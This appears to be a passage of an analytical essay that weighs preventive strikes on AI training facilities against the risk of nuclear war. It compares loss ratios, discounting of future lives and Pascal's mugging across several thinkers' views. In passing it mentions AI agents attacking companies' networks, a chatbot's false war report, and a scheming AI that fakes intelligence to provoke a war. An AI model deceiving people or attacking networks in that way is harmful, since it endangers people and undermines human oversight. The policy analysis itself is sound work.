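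Toby Ord's 1 in 1,000 understates the risk of lasting damage from a full-scale war, because it allows for the chance that no such war happens this century. Shulman and Thornley report that he puts the probability of such a war at about 5 percent. Together, his two figures imply that a full-scale war would have about a 2 percent chance of destroying humanity's prospects, which makes extinction at most 50 times as bad as the war. Someone who trusts the lower estimates of extinction from nuclear winter, around 1 in 10,000, could defend a much higher ratio, but only by assuming that the war does no other permanent harm.

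That assumption is hard to defend. If a war has a 10 percent chance of leaving the world with governments or values that make the future half as good, the expected lasting damage is 5 percent of the future's value, even if extinction is impossible. Nobody has evidence for the 10 percent figure. A war might also frighten the survivors into building better institutions, and the gains and losses might nearly cancel out. The estimate of lasting damage should leave out the war's effect on AI development, because the estimate of risk reduction already includes it.

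### Reasons to count future people less

Many philosophers deny that we have strong reasons to bring more happy people into existence. On person-affecting views, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who are never born lose nothing. The loss ratio for the worst war stays near 1.6 on these views.

Person-affecting views have their own problems. Nearly everyone agrees that creating a child certain to live in agony would be wrong, so possible people seem to count when their lives would be bad. Supporters of these views need to explain why possible people don't count when their lives would be good. Parfit added that big decisions change who meets whom and therefore who is born. If a nuclear war ruined the world for people living two centuries later, they could not complain that it had harmed them, because without it they would never have existed. On a strict person-affecting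 view, therefore, neither the war's lasting damage to later generations nor the future lives prevented by extinction would count.

Someone who holds such a view can still think extinction is worse than the deaths it involves. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what we do, from medical research to raising children, would lose its point if we knew humanity would soon end. Others think humanity is worth preserving for its own sake. Reasons like these might double or triple the ratio of 1.6, but they seem unlikely to raise it to 1,000.

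Governments usually discount the future, giving a cost or benefit less weight the later it comes. According to Shulman and Thornley, the US Environmental Protection Agency uses rates of 2 and 3 percent a year, and the White House office that reviews regulations tells agencies to use 3 and 7. At 2 percent, one death today counts as much as 400 million deaths in a thousand years. If 100 million people would be born every year forever, they count as five billion people at 2 percent, which makes extinction about 2.5 times as bad as billions of deaths. At 7 percent, it is about 1.9 times as bad.

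A government has good reason to discount money, because a dollar invested today can pay for more safety later. It is much harder to justify counting people for less because they are born later. The economist Frank Ramsey called this ethically indefensible in 1928, and most philosophers who have written about it since agree. The better reason to discount future lives is that something else might kill everyone before those people are born. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change from 2006, used a rate of 0.1 percent a year to account for that risk. At that rate, 100 million births a year count as 100 billion lives, and extinction is between 11 and 21 times as bad as a war that kills billions, depending on how much lasting damage the war does.

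David Thorstad, who also doubts a rapid take-off in AI, has turned this into a general objection to very large estimates of the future's value. Suppose every century carries the same chance, r, of ending humanity, and each century that humanity lives through is worth v. If humanity survives the present century, it can expect future centuries worth v ÷ r. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving by f × r, so the gain is f × r × v ÷ r, or f × v. Removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth one century of human life, whatever the value of r. People who are most alarmed about extinction tend to think that r is high, but a high r also means that the future they hope to save is likely to be shorter.

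In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad argues that estimates like Bostrom's assume that risk will stay extremely low for an extremely long time. With ten billion births per century, 10 million billion lives would take a million centuries, so the average risk would have to be about one in a million per century. Ord puts the total existential risk in the present century at one in six. Both figures can be right only if humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be almost perfectly safe afterwards. Ord expects something like this, as do people who hope that a superintelligence that shares our values will protect us. Thorstad doubts it, because he sees no convincing reason to expect the danger to fall so far and stay there.

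He also objects that such estimates assume the Earth, or the galaxy, will hold as many people as it can. Birth rates have been falling nearly everywhere, and many demographers expect the world's population to peak this century and then shrink. If each generation were three-quarters the size of the one before, all future generations together would total only 24 billion people, three times the size of the present one, and the ratio would be between 5 and 6.

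The future might also be long but bad. People could live under permanent tyranny, or keep vast numbers of animals or digital minds in misery. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the future is as bad as a good future would be good. The bad cases then cancel some of the good ones, so 100 billion expected lives count as 80 billion. If lasting damage is 5 percent, this lowers the ratio only from 11 to 10. The chance of a bad future matters much more to people who think preventing suffering is far more important than creating happiness, because they may think the future has no positive value overall. If so, the ratio for them is 1.6 or lower, unless they expect the AI to create the misery.

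### Torres's charge

Émile Torres, a philosopher who promoted longtermism for about a decade before turning against it, thinks this kind of reasoning can justify almost any atrocity. In *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* (Truthdig, 2023), Torres borrows an example from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. The CIA tells the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. A president who took Bostrom's arithmetic literally might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons, because a millionth of 10 million billion lives is 10 billion, and Germany has about 84 million people.

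Someone who counts future lives properly would probably not reach that conclusion. A nuclear attack on Germany must have more than a one-in-a-million chance of starting a war that ends humanity, so the same arithmetic would forbid it. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because most people think that killing 84 million innocent people would be monstrous even if it had no chance of causing extinction.

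Torres also cites Yudkowsky's reply on social media, three days after the TIME essay appeared, to someone who asked how many people may die to prevent AGI. Yudkowsky answered that there should be more than enough survivors in close contact to keep the species going, and that they should have a sustainable food supply, because then there would still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday". Torres notes that estimates of a viable population range from 150 people to 40,000, and concludes that Yudkowsky would allow more than eight billion people to die.

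Yudkowsky later deleted the remark, apparently because he feared people would read it as support for a nuclear first strike. Torres accepts that Yudkowsky proposes only conventional attacks, but thinks this makes little difference if the result is a nuclear war.

If AGI were certain to kill everyone, somebody who cared only about people alive today could agree with the remark, because any number of survivors would be better than none. But Yudkowsky's stated reason was the future among the stars. If AGI were less than certain to kill everyone, the number of survivors he named would be enough only if nearly all the value at stake lies in the future. Counting only people alive now, a war that left 40,000 survivors would be practically as bad as extinction, so the loss ratio would be about 1.

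He thinks catastrophe is nearly certain without a ban, so he doesn't need a view about future people to accept some risk of war. Torres's objection applies better to people who put the probability of catastrophe at a few percent and justify the risk of war by the number of people who could live in the future.

Torres groups longtermism with six related ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL and treats them as a dangerous movement. In Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan agrees that the term identifies philosophical assumptions behind many conversations in Silicon Valley, but objects that Torres rarely separates those assumptions from what particular people believe. Torres puts Yudkowsky, who wants to pause AI research indefinitely, in the same group as the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history.

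In a 2025 Truthdig article, *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres also argues that when Yudkowsky and Soares warn of human extinction, they count technologically altered descendants as human and would not mind if these replaced our species. Torres quotes Yudkowsky saying that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, "I would ultimately make that trade-off". Yudkowsky added that this is not the choice we face.

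Torres agrees with Yudkowsky that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and wants to ban it permanently, though Torres thinks it is nowhere near. The two would therefore forbid the same training runs for different reasons. Their disagreement has little effect on the loss ratio as long as both expect a long future, because the ratio stops growing once the number of future lives is large. It matters more for what counts as an AI catastrophe. Torres would call it a catastrophe if contented machines replaced us, while Yudkowsky might not.

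### What governments would pay to prevent a catastrophe

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, but they concede something close to Torres's point. They say the longtermist argument "overshoots" because, if failing to bring future generations into existence is an overwhelming loss, governments should impose extreme burdens on people alive today for minuscule reductions in existential risk. They think voters would reject such a policy, so a democratic government can't use the argument. They prefer ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they say justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now.

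They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people and consider a ten-year American programme that would lower its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The programme includes vaccines, earlier detection of new diseases, measures against nuclear war and research on AI safety. They value its benefits in these steps:

- A catastrophe would kill at least 5/9 of the world's people, so the programme lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
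- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7 percent for ten years, that is $646 billion.

They expect the programme to cost less than $400 billion, so it passes the cost-benefit test. These assumptions are cautious. They think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would belong to Americans alive today, so the programme passes even without counting the next generation. Voters who care about later generations could pay for their protection separately. If Americans were willing to give $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation.

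*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI alone. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's GDP to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3 percent of those it threatened. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so an average American should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1 percent risk of death.

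How much of that is worth spending depends on how much it reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, AI poses a one-time, 1 percent risk of killing everyone about ten years from now. Unlimited spending could halve that risk, and spending one year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. He finds it best to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If people also care about a future generation as large as the present one, the best figure rises to 29.5 percent.

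The results are very sensitive to the inputs. Spending is worthwhile at all only if roughly this product is greater than 1:

effectiveness of spending × years available × value of the lives that spending could save, in years of GDP.

In the main case the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the product would be 0.3, and the best amount to spend would be zero. Jones ran his model 10 million times with different values. The result was zero in a third of the runs, but the average was 8.1 percent of GDP a year, about four times the share that America's biggest technology companies are spending on computing clusters in 2026. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's conclusion that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

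These calculations show only how much consumption a society should give up to reduce AI risk. Even if the answer is a tenth of its income, which implies an enormous danger, it doesn't follow that a strike is justified. A strike would require people to accept one risk of death to reduce another, and putting a price on life doesn't help compare the two because the same price applies to both.

The earlier estimate was that a strike would reduce the risk of AI catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points. If the catastrophe means extinction, that reduction is worth $60,000 to the average person at Jones's value of $10 million per life. If the strike also adds 5 points to the risk of a nuclear war that kills five billion of the world's eight billion people, it raises the average person's risk of death by about 3.1 points, a loss of $312,500. Valuing a life at $1 million or $100 million changes both sums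 by the same factor, so the strike's harm still looks about five times as large as its benefit.

Shulman and Thornley's method is even less favourable to a strike, because they treat full-scale nuclear war as a global catastrophe in its own right. The strike in the example would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points and raise it by 5, a net increase of 4.4 points. Their cautious value of $646 billion per 0.1 points puts the cost to Americans at about $28 trillion. They also note that cost-benefit analysis gives more weight to preventing nuclear war than longtermism does, because such a war is much more likely to kill billions of people than to end humanity.

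Governments can also cancel a spending programme, such as safety research, after a year or two if it turns out to be useless, and lose only the money. The more they spend on measures that work, the less danger is left for a strike to remove.

Jones's version with one future generation suggests a ratio between the extremes. He assumes that the future generation is as large as the present one and that a newborn's life is worth twice the remaining life of an average adult, which triples the loss from extinction. On these assumptions, extinction is between four and five times as bad as a war that kills five billion people. A strike would then justify four to five percentage points of added risk of such a war for each point of AI risk it removed.

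### Being unsure which view is right

Many people are unsure whether to count only people alive now, which makes an AI catastrophe 1.6 times as bad as a nuclear war, or to count a vast future, which makes it 20 times as bad if lasting damage is 5 percent. Someone who thinks the two views are equally likely to be right might average these ratios and get 10.8. But they could just as well average how bad a nuclear war is compared with an AI catastrophe. Those ratios are 0.625 and 0.05, which average about 0.34, and inverting that average makes an AI catastrophe only about 3 times as bad.

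The two averages differ because each makes a hidden assumption. Averaging 1.6 and 20 assumes that a nuclear war is equally bad on both views, and averaging the reverse ratios assumes that an AI catastrophe is. Neither assumption is true. If anything is equally bad on both views, it is probably the death of one person now living. With that as the common unit, the losses on the view that counts 10 million billion future people are so large that they determine nearly all of the average. The answer is then almost exactly 20, even for somebody who gives that view only a 1 percent chance of being right.

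Most people would find it strange to let a moral theory they nearly reject decide whether to risk a nuclear war. Bostrom and Ord have suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral view has seats in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain. Delegates with 1 percent of the seats could win concessions on matters they care about greatly, such as refuges, but couldn't dictate the decision on a strike. If the seats were split evenly between the two sides, they would probably settle on a ratio between 1.6 and 20, but the bargaining gives no formula for where in that range.

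## Working through the numbers

Once a government has settled on a loss ratio, it still has to combine it with the other estimates. Three of these are fixed in the table below: the facility accounts for 30 percent of the AI danger, an attack has an 80 percent chance of stopping the run, and stopping the run permanently removes a quarter of the facility's share of the danger. Multiplying these shows that a strike removes, on average, 6 percent of the total AI danger, however large someone believes that danger to be. The last four columns give the break-even war risk for four loss ratios.

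| Chance of AI catastrophe | Risk reduction | Ratio 1.6 | Ratio 20 | Ratio 80 | Ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.12 points | 0.19% | 2.4% | 9.6% | above 100% |
| 10% | 0.6 points | 0.96% | 12% | 48% | above 100% |
| 95% | 5.7 points | 9.1% | above 100% | above 100% | above 100% |

When we count only people alive now, the ratio is 1.6 if the war kills five billion people and 80 if it kills 100 million. When we count a vast future, the ratio is 20 if the war would spoil 5 percent of that future and 1,000 if it would spoil 0.1 percent.

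The estimated increase in the risk of a large nuclear exchange from a strike ranged from 1 to 20 percentage points, with a middle estimate of 5 and a weighted average of 8. The estimate covered only large exchanges, so it doesn't apply to the column for 80. A strike that risked a limited nuclear war would also risk a full one, which would probably account for most of the expected deaths.

A break-even above 100 percent means that no risk of war would be too high. The top right cell comes to 120 percent, so someone who accepts its inputs should order a strike to remove a 1-in-800 chance of extinction, even if the strike were certain to start a war that killed five billion people. That is a good reason to recheck the inputs. They assume that the strike saves 0.12 percent of the future and the war spoils 0.1 percent of it, and nobody knows either number to within a factor of ten. If the war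 would spoil 2 percent of the future, the break-even falls to 6 percent.

A commenter on *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, a copy of Yudkowsky's TIME essay posted on the forum LessWrong, guessed that nearly everybody would call the proposal deranged if the AI risk were about 1 percent and would join the fight against AI if it were 50 percent or more. The table's figures roughly fit that guess if only people alive today are counted. The break-even war risk is about 0.1 percent when the AI risk is 1 percent, and 4.8 percent, close to the middle estimate of the war risk, when the AI risk is 50 percent.

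### Three people

The first person is a forecaster who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 2 percent and counts only people alive today. Her estimate is high for someone with her outlook, since the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls any such estimate a wild guess but thinks AI doom is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

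A strike would lower her estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe by 0.12 percentage points, which saves 9.6 million lives on average. If a nuclear war would kill five billion people, the strike breaks even when it adds 0.19 points of war risk, or about one chance in 520. She therefore opposes it whether it adds 5 points or only 1. At 5 points, she would favour a strike only if she put the chance of AI catastrophe above 52 percent. If she instead believed the Los Alamos scientists, who expect little soot to reach the stratosphere, the war would kill about 500 million and the break-even would rise to 1.9 points. She would then favour a strike only if she also thought the war risk was near the bottom of the range. Her opposition depends mainly on her low estimate of the AI danger, and with that estimate fixed, both the death toll and the war risk would have to be lower to reverse it.

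The second person is a worried AI researcher. He puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, and he is unsure about the soot, so he expects a large exchange to kill 1.4 billion people on average. By his estimates, a strike saves an average of 48 million lives by reducing the AI risk. If it adds 5 percentage points to the risk of war, it also kills an average of 70 million people, so he opposes it. He would support the strike if he thought it added less than 3.4 points, for example 2.

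Small changes in his assumptions would change the researcher's mind. If he counts only the living, extinction is 5.7 times as bad as the war he expects, and the strike is justified once that ratio reaches 8.3. If he also counts future generations and thinks the war would spoil 5 percent of the future, the ratio is about 20 and his break-even is 12 points. Raising his estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 20 percent has a similar effect, because the strike then saves 96 million lives. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), leading researchers routinely debate odds of "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher". A single conversation could move him from one of those figures to the next, which would change his answer on a strike.

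Yudkowsky is the third. At a 95 percent chance of catastrophe, the strike saves an expected 456 million lives, while a 5-point risk of the worst nuclear war would take an expected 250 million. His break-even risk is 9.1 points, above the middle estimate and just above the weighted average of 8, but well below 20.

This simple version is unfair to him because it ignores the overlap between the two disasters. If the strike went ahead and no war followed, the people a war would have killed would still have an 89 percent chance of dying in the AI catastrophe. How much life the war would take from them therefore depends on when superintelligence arrives. In the podcast interview *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Soares says it could arrive that year or take ten years, and probably won't take twenty.

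Suppose people have forty years left on average and extinction would come in ten. Each victim of the war then loses about 13 years of life expectancy instead of forty, and the reduction in AI risk gives everyone on Earth about 1.7 years. The break-even is 21 points, above even the high estimate of the war risk. If extinction is twenty years away, the break-even is about 8 points, because each victim of the war loses more life expectancy.

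So Yudkowsky can support a strike without counting future people if he is nearly sure of catastrophe and expects it soon. Lawfare's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says the book's thesis depends on three questions it doesn't settle: how hard it is to align an AI with human wishes, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. To be 95 percent sure overall, someone needs to be about 98 percent sure on each. At 80 percent on each, overall confidence is 51 percent, and the break-even with extinction ten years away falls from 21 points to about 6.

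The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2023), in *Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy*, grants that the proposal may make sense for somebody as certain as Yudkowsky, but questions whether that certainty would still be justified in a world where governments feared AI enough to risk nuclear war over it. Those governments could also spend billions or trillions on safety research and bring in far more scientists, so the chance of catastrophe should be lower than in our world. An estimate made for today's world is therefore the wrong one to use when deciding whether to enforce a ban.

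### Changing one input at a time

The researcher who counts future people is the most useful test case, because he starts out in favour of a strike. Each row below changes only one thing, and his loss ratio is 20 throughout.

| Change | Risk reduction (points) | Break-even (points) | Added war risk (points) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 12 | 5 | Strike |
| The strike buys only a year, which removes a tenth of the danger | 0.24 | 4.8 | 5 | Hold back, narrowly |
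| The intelligence is only 70% reliable | 0.27 | 5.4 | 5 | Strike, narrowly |
| A major war speeds up military AI and adds 3 points of AI risk | 0 | 0 | 5 | Hold back |
| A standing threat deters 80% of the time | 2.5 | 50 | 1.5 | Threaten |
| The threat deters 1% of the time and drives the rival to train in secret | 0.12 | 2.5 | 5.5 | Don't threaten |

Delay alone is enough to reverse the verdict, and it also weakens Yudkowsky's case. If safety work needs thirty years and the strike gains one, his break-even, assuming extinction is ten years away, drops from 21 points to about 6. Roughly half of those 6 points come from people living a year longer.

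The row on intelligence assumes, as before, that a wrongly bombed country leaves the agreement and trains in secret, adding 0.5 points of AI risk. On these numbers, the evidence has to be right at least 68 percent of the time. titotal worries that somebody could fake it. A scheming AI could invent a cluster in a nuclear-armed country and spread the claim through a disinformation campaign like the one before the Iraq war. Commenters replied that an AI able to outwit all of humanity would hardly need a nuclear war, and one added that a war would do it a good deal of harm. They are probably right about a superintelligence. But the false report about the Chinese ship in 2026 came from a chatbot that wasn't scheming, so the 68 percent threshold matters even without a scheming AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think coordination between states could lower the chance of hitting data centres that only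 run consumer services.

The military row uses the middle column of the escalation estimate, in which a strike has a 20 percent chance of causing a major war. Suppose such a war, even without nuclear weapons, raised the chance of AI catastrophe by 3 points, from about 10 percent to 13. A 20 percent chance of that rise adds 0.6 points on average, which cancels the strike's entire expected gain. A rise of that size is plausible, though no one has measured it. Rendall and colleagues point out that automated nuclear decision-making might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and that the Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" that partly automated retaliation. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* doubts that any government will hand a launch decision to a machine, but it names three ways AI may already be raising the risk that people start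 a war: arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines. A shooting war between the leading AI powers would intensify all three.

The same worry can count in favour of a strike, since an unchecked race also makes war more likely. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* warns that some leaders might choose war because it would suit them personally while they use AI to entrench their power. *Against racing to AGI* adds that a race leaves less time to calm crises and negotiate agreements. If a strike prevented 2 points of this war risk, the net risk it added would fall from 5 points to 3. The researcher who counts only the living, and whose break-even is 3.4 points, would then favour a strike.

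The two rows about threats are the furthest apart. When a threat works, the forbidden run never starts and all 3 points of danger from the facility disappear, which is far better than bombing it. The problem is the 80 percent figure. titotal imagines Xi Jinping giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI or face Chinese airstrikes on Silicon Valley, and puts the chance that Washington would comply below 1 percent. Giving in would invite another ultimatum. Washington would more likely hide the data centres and speed up the research, with less care for safety.

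Several commenters objected that Yudkowsky was describing a treaty, with requests, negotiations and sanctions before any threat of force. That is fair, and an alliance that obeyed its own ban would be more persuasive than one rival threatening another. titotal answered that a clause allowing airstrikes on nuclear-armed states makes a difference only after such a state has defied the treaty, and by then the situation closely resembles the ultimatum. He accepted that the threat might work if an AI had already killed millions of people, because both sides would then see large clusters as weapons. Before such a disaster, the chance that a threat would work against a superpower seems closer to 1 percent than to 80. A smaller state with few chips might well give in.

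### Wars that stay conventional

The break-even rule includes only the harm from nuclear war. The largest harm it omits is probably a major war in which nobody uses nuclear weapons. Under the middle estimates, there is a 20 percent chance of a major war and a one-in-five chance that such a war turns nuclear, which leaves a 16 percent chance of a large conventional war.

Any estimate of how many people the war would kill is a guess. If it would kill 10 million, the strike's expected death toll is 1.6 million. If it would kill 75 million, about as many as died in the Second World War, the expected toll is 12 million. That is more than the 9.6 million lives the forecaster expects a strike to save, so she should oppose the strike even if neither side had nuclear weapons. A war toll of 75 million also lowers the break-even from 3.4 points to 2.6 for the researcher who counts only the living, but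 it barely affects Yudkowsky's calculation.

If a strike also added 5 percentage points to the risk of a limited nuclear war that killed 100 million people, the expected death toll would rise by another 5 million.

### An agreed halt

Now suppose the governments could agree to a halt that achieves half the risk reduction without a strike. The reduction might be smaller because some countries cheat, or because better algorithms let countries do more with the computers they are still allowed to use. Such a halt would lower a 10 percent risk by 0.3 percentage points and add no war risk.

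The case for the strike rests on the remaining 0.3 points. For the researcher with a ratio of 20, they are worth 6 points of war risk, which is slightly more than the 5 the strike adds but less than the weighted average of 8. For the researcher who counts only people now alive, they are worth 1.7 points, and the halt is much better. Yudkowsky's break-even falls from 21 points to about 10, so he would still prefer the strike if he had to choose.

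He doesn't quite have to choose, since he and Soares most want an agreed halt and regard force as a way to keep it in place. The disagreement is over whether a halt can last without the threat of force. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. One of titotal's commenters noted that most treaties work without such threats, because countries expect that if they stopped obeying, others would stop too or impose sanctions. A country that has already refused to join is a harder case. But to be justified, the strike has to be better than the best halt the others can still get, including one that the country joins late and on generous terms.

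### Signs of a comparison gone wrong

The researcher's verdict shows the most common warning sign: the decision depends on one guessed number. His figure is 3.4 points or 12 depending on whether he counts future people, and no experiment can settle which is right. A government can adjust a budget to allow for this sort of uncertainty, but it must either order an airstrike or not. In *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, a blog post about how much a government should spend on AI safety, halving the risk lowers the best budget from 15.3 percent of GDP to 8.3 percent.

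A change in an estimate is also a bad sign when it comes from a change in method. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* rejects as completely wrong an adjustment its author once used, which lowered the estimate more than tenfold. The estimate is now 42.22 percent before allowing for other people's views and 17.42 percent afterwards. If we count only the living and expect 1.4 billion war deaths, the first figure gives a break-even of about 14 points and the second about 6. A tenfold reduction in the first would give less than 1.5. The author's evidence about AI also changed over the year, but the paper attributes most of the increase to the new model. The two decimal places don't show how reliable the estimate is.

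Small adjustments in the same direction are harder to spot. If the researcher raises four of his estimates by a quarter each (the chance of catastrophe, the facility's share, the chance that the attack works and the fraction of danger removed), none of the new values looks unreasonable, but together they raise his break-even from 3.4 points to 8.4. Someone who already wants or dreads a strike will tend to shift all four estimates the same way without noticing.

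A Chinese official who used the researcher's numbers and believed that the most dangerous training run was in Virginia would reach the same conclusion about bombing Virginia. An American planner who accepts the arithmetic in one direction but rejects it in the other is relying on a belief that isn't in the table, most likely that American developers are more careful or that Chinese intelligence is less reliable. Either belief could be true, but it should be listed among the inputs with its own number so that other people can dispute it.

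## Can a speculative danger outweigh a familiar one?

Many critics of a strike think the calculations are wrong to treat a 10 percent chance of AI catastrophe and a 5 percent chance of nuclear war as the same kind of number. Nuclear weapons exist, and two of them have destroyed cities, while the belief that a superintelligence would kill everyone rests on a chain of arguments about something that does not exist. On this view, a government that multiplies each probability by the size of the loss and compares the products is treating the AI estimate as a measurement when it is a guess.

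Vice made this argument most bluntly in 2023, when it accused Yudkowsky of "inventing a monster" and expecting world leaders to share his fear of it. Part of its case is now out of date, because it called the systems of the time "stochastic parrots", programs with no mind of their own. That phrase poorly describes the agents that organised an attack on another company in July 2026.

Biddle thinks the false report about the Chinese ship was a more realistic path to doomsday than rogue AI, and compares the agents that broke into other companies' networks to a guided missile that veers off course after somebody launches it. The break-ins are alarming, but they don't show that the agents have desires. The Effective Altruism Forum essay against nuclear brinkmanship makes a narrower objection, addressed to the many readers who put the odds of an AI apocalypse far below 100 percent.

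James Fearon makes the most careful argument against relying on speculative dangers. In his chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection, he asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. He calls the resulting debate Calvinball, after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If we assume AI could have any power that physics allows, somebody can always imagine a way around each safeguard, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all such work everywhere, by force if necessary. Fearon takes this as a reason to reject the assumption. He would rather start from what even a superintelligence could not do, such as guess the result of a coin that a general tosses in private.

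Yudkowsky would accept much of the conclusion that Fearon finds absurd. Fearon also writes that he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten people on their own, which is the danger a strike is supposed to prevent. His chapter is mostly about what one state could do to another with AI, and his scepticism about that is persuasive.

### How familiar is nuclear war?

A danger can be familiar because we know what it does or because we know how often it happens. Nuclear weapons are familiar only in the first way. The only two used in war were dropped in 1945 on Japan, which had none. Since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, no two nuclear powers have fought a major war, so nobody can estimate from past cases how often a limited attack escalates into a nuclear exchange.

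Even the damage from a nuclear war is only partly familiar. Estimates of billions of deaths, including Vice's warning that a war would starve billions, come from disputed models of smoke and harvests, not from experience. If we may count only the kinds of harm that have already happened, we must also exclude most of the predicted deaths in a nuclear war.

The long record without nuclear use may also be less reassuring than it looks. Weiner (2023), a critic of deterrence, notes that accounts of Cold War near-misses usually suggest that cooler heads prevail. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas has argued instead that we were lucky. Rendall and colleagues think deterrence is almost certain to fail in the long run, though states have come to behave as if it will work forever. If the chance of a war that kills more than 10 million people is a quarter of a percent a year, as the median nuclear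 expert implied, the cumulative chance passes 50 percent within 300 years.

Rendall and colleagues also answer Fearon that something hard to conceive of need not be improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and biological warfare has turned out to be a real risk. Their point is correct, but it only removes a reason for confidence that AI is safe. Some dangers that were hard to assess turned out not to exist. Physicists building the first atomic bomb wondered whether it might set fire to the atmosphere, and their calculations showed that it could not.

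The critics are right that an argument can contain a mistake that nobody has noticed, but we can allow for this without ignoring the argument. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg described how in a 2010 paper about claims that some disaster is nearly impossible, and their method works equally well on claims that one is nearly certain. Suppose the case for AI catastrophe has an even chance of being sound, and that the probability of catastrophe is 95 percent if it is sound and 2 percent if it isn't. The overall probability is then 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 2 = 48.5 percent. If we count only people now alive and expect the war to kill five billion of them, the break-even war risk falls from 9.1 points to 4.7, just below the middle estimate of 5.

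That large discount matters, but a person would have to think the argument about 91 percent likely to be unsound to bring the overall figure down to 10 percent. Survey respondents who answer 10 percent have presumably already made some allowance for this doubt, so cutting their figure again because the danger is speculative would count the same doubt twice.

### Tiny probabilities and huge stakes

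Another worry is that the case for a strike depends on multiplying a minute probability by an enormous loss. Yudkowsky himself named this puzzle Pascal's mugging in 2007. A stranger asks you for five dollars and says that, if you refuse, he will use magic powers to kill more people than you can imagine. He is almost certainly lying. But he can always name a number of victims so large that the expected loss outweighs five dollars, even though you think the chance he is honest is tiny. Someone who followed expected value strictly would pay him, and then pay the next stranger who tried it.

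Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to think that any safe benefit, however large, is worth giving up for some tiny chance of a big enough prize. Few people like this view, but Hayden Wilkinson defended it in a 2022 paper because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He argues, for instance, that people who reject it may have to let their choices depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, even though they can't affect that.

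Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed how hard it is to weigh small probabilities against vast gains without accepting something implausible. In their example, a dying woman has a ticket that gives her one more year of life. She can swap it for one that gives ten times as many years and has a 99.9 percent chance of working. That looks like an excellent trade, and so does each further swap, which again multiplies the years by ten and the chance of working by 0.999. After 10,000 swaps, her ticket promises an unimaginably long life but has only about 1 chance in 22,000 of working. She must accept this result, turn down a vast gain at some point to avoid a minute loss of probability, or claim that every swap was an improvement and yet the last ticket is worse than the first.

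Most people who argue about strikes on data centres are not relying on tiny probabilities. When Yudkowsky warned in TIME that AI would kill everyone, he wrote that he did not mean "maybe possibly some remote chance". For the worried researcher, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, a strike lowers that chance by 1 in 170. For someone who accepts the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent, it lowers it by about 1 in 4,400. Both reductions are larger than the yearly risk of death on the road, roughly 1 in 8,000, for which Americans fasten their seat belts.

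The mugger's arithmetic also works less well here than in the original story, because a strike puts future lives at risk too. Take a person who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million but counts 10 million billion future lives. A strike that removes 6 percent of that chance saves 600 million future lives on average. But if a nuclear war would spoil 5 percent of the future, and the strike adds even 1 percentage point of war risk, it also loses the equivalent of 5 trillion future lives on average. Someone who applies this reasoning consistently, with such a low estimate of the AI danger, should strongly oppose the strike. Huge stakes can justify a strike on tiny probabilities only if one assumes that the war would do almost no lasting harm.

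Some people would ignore any probability below a threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, because a healthy man of 56 ignores a similar chance of dying in the next day. The researcher's figure is well above this threshold, and the superforecasters' 1 in 4,400 is also above it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week discussion, the sceptics ended with a median of 0.12 percent. By their estimate, a strike would reduce the danger by 0.7 chances in 10,000, which is below the threshold. An agreement that removed the entire danger would reduce it by 12 in 10,000, so they should still take an agreement seriously. One problem with this method is that a government can push any danger below the threshold by dividing its decisions into small enough pieces.

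### Deciding without exact odds

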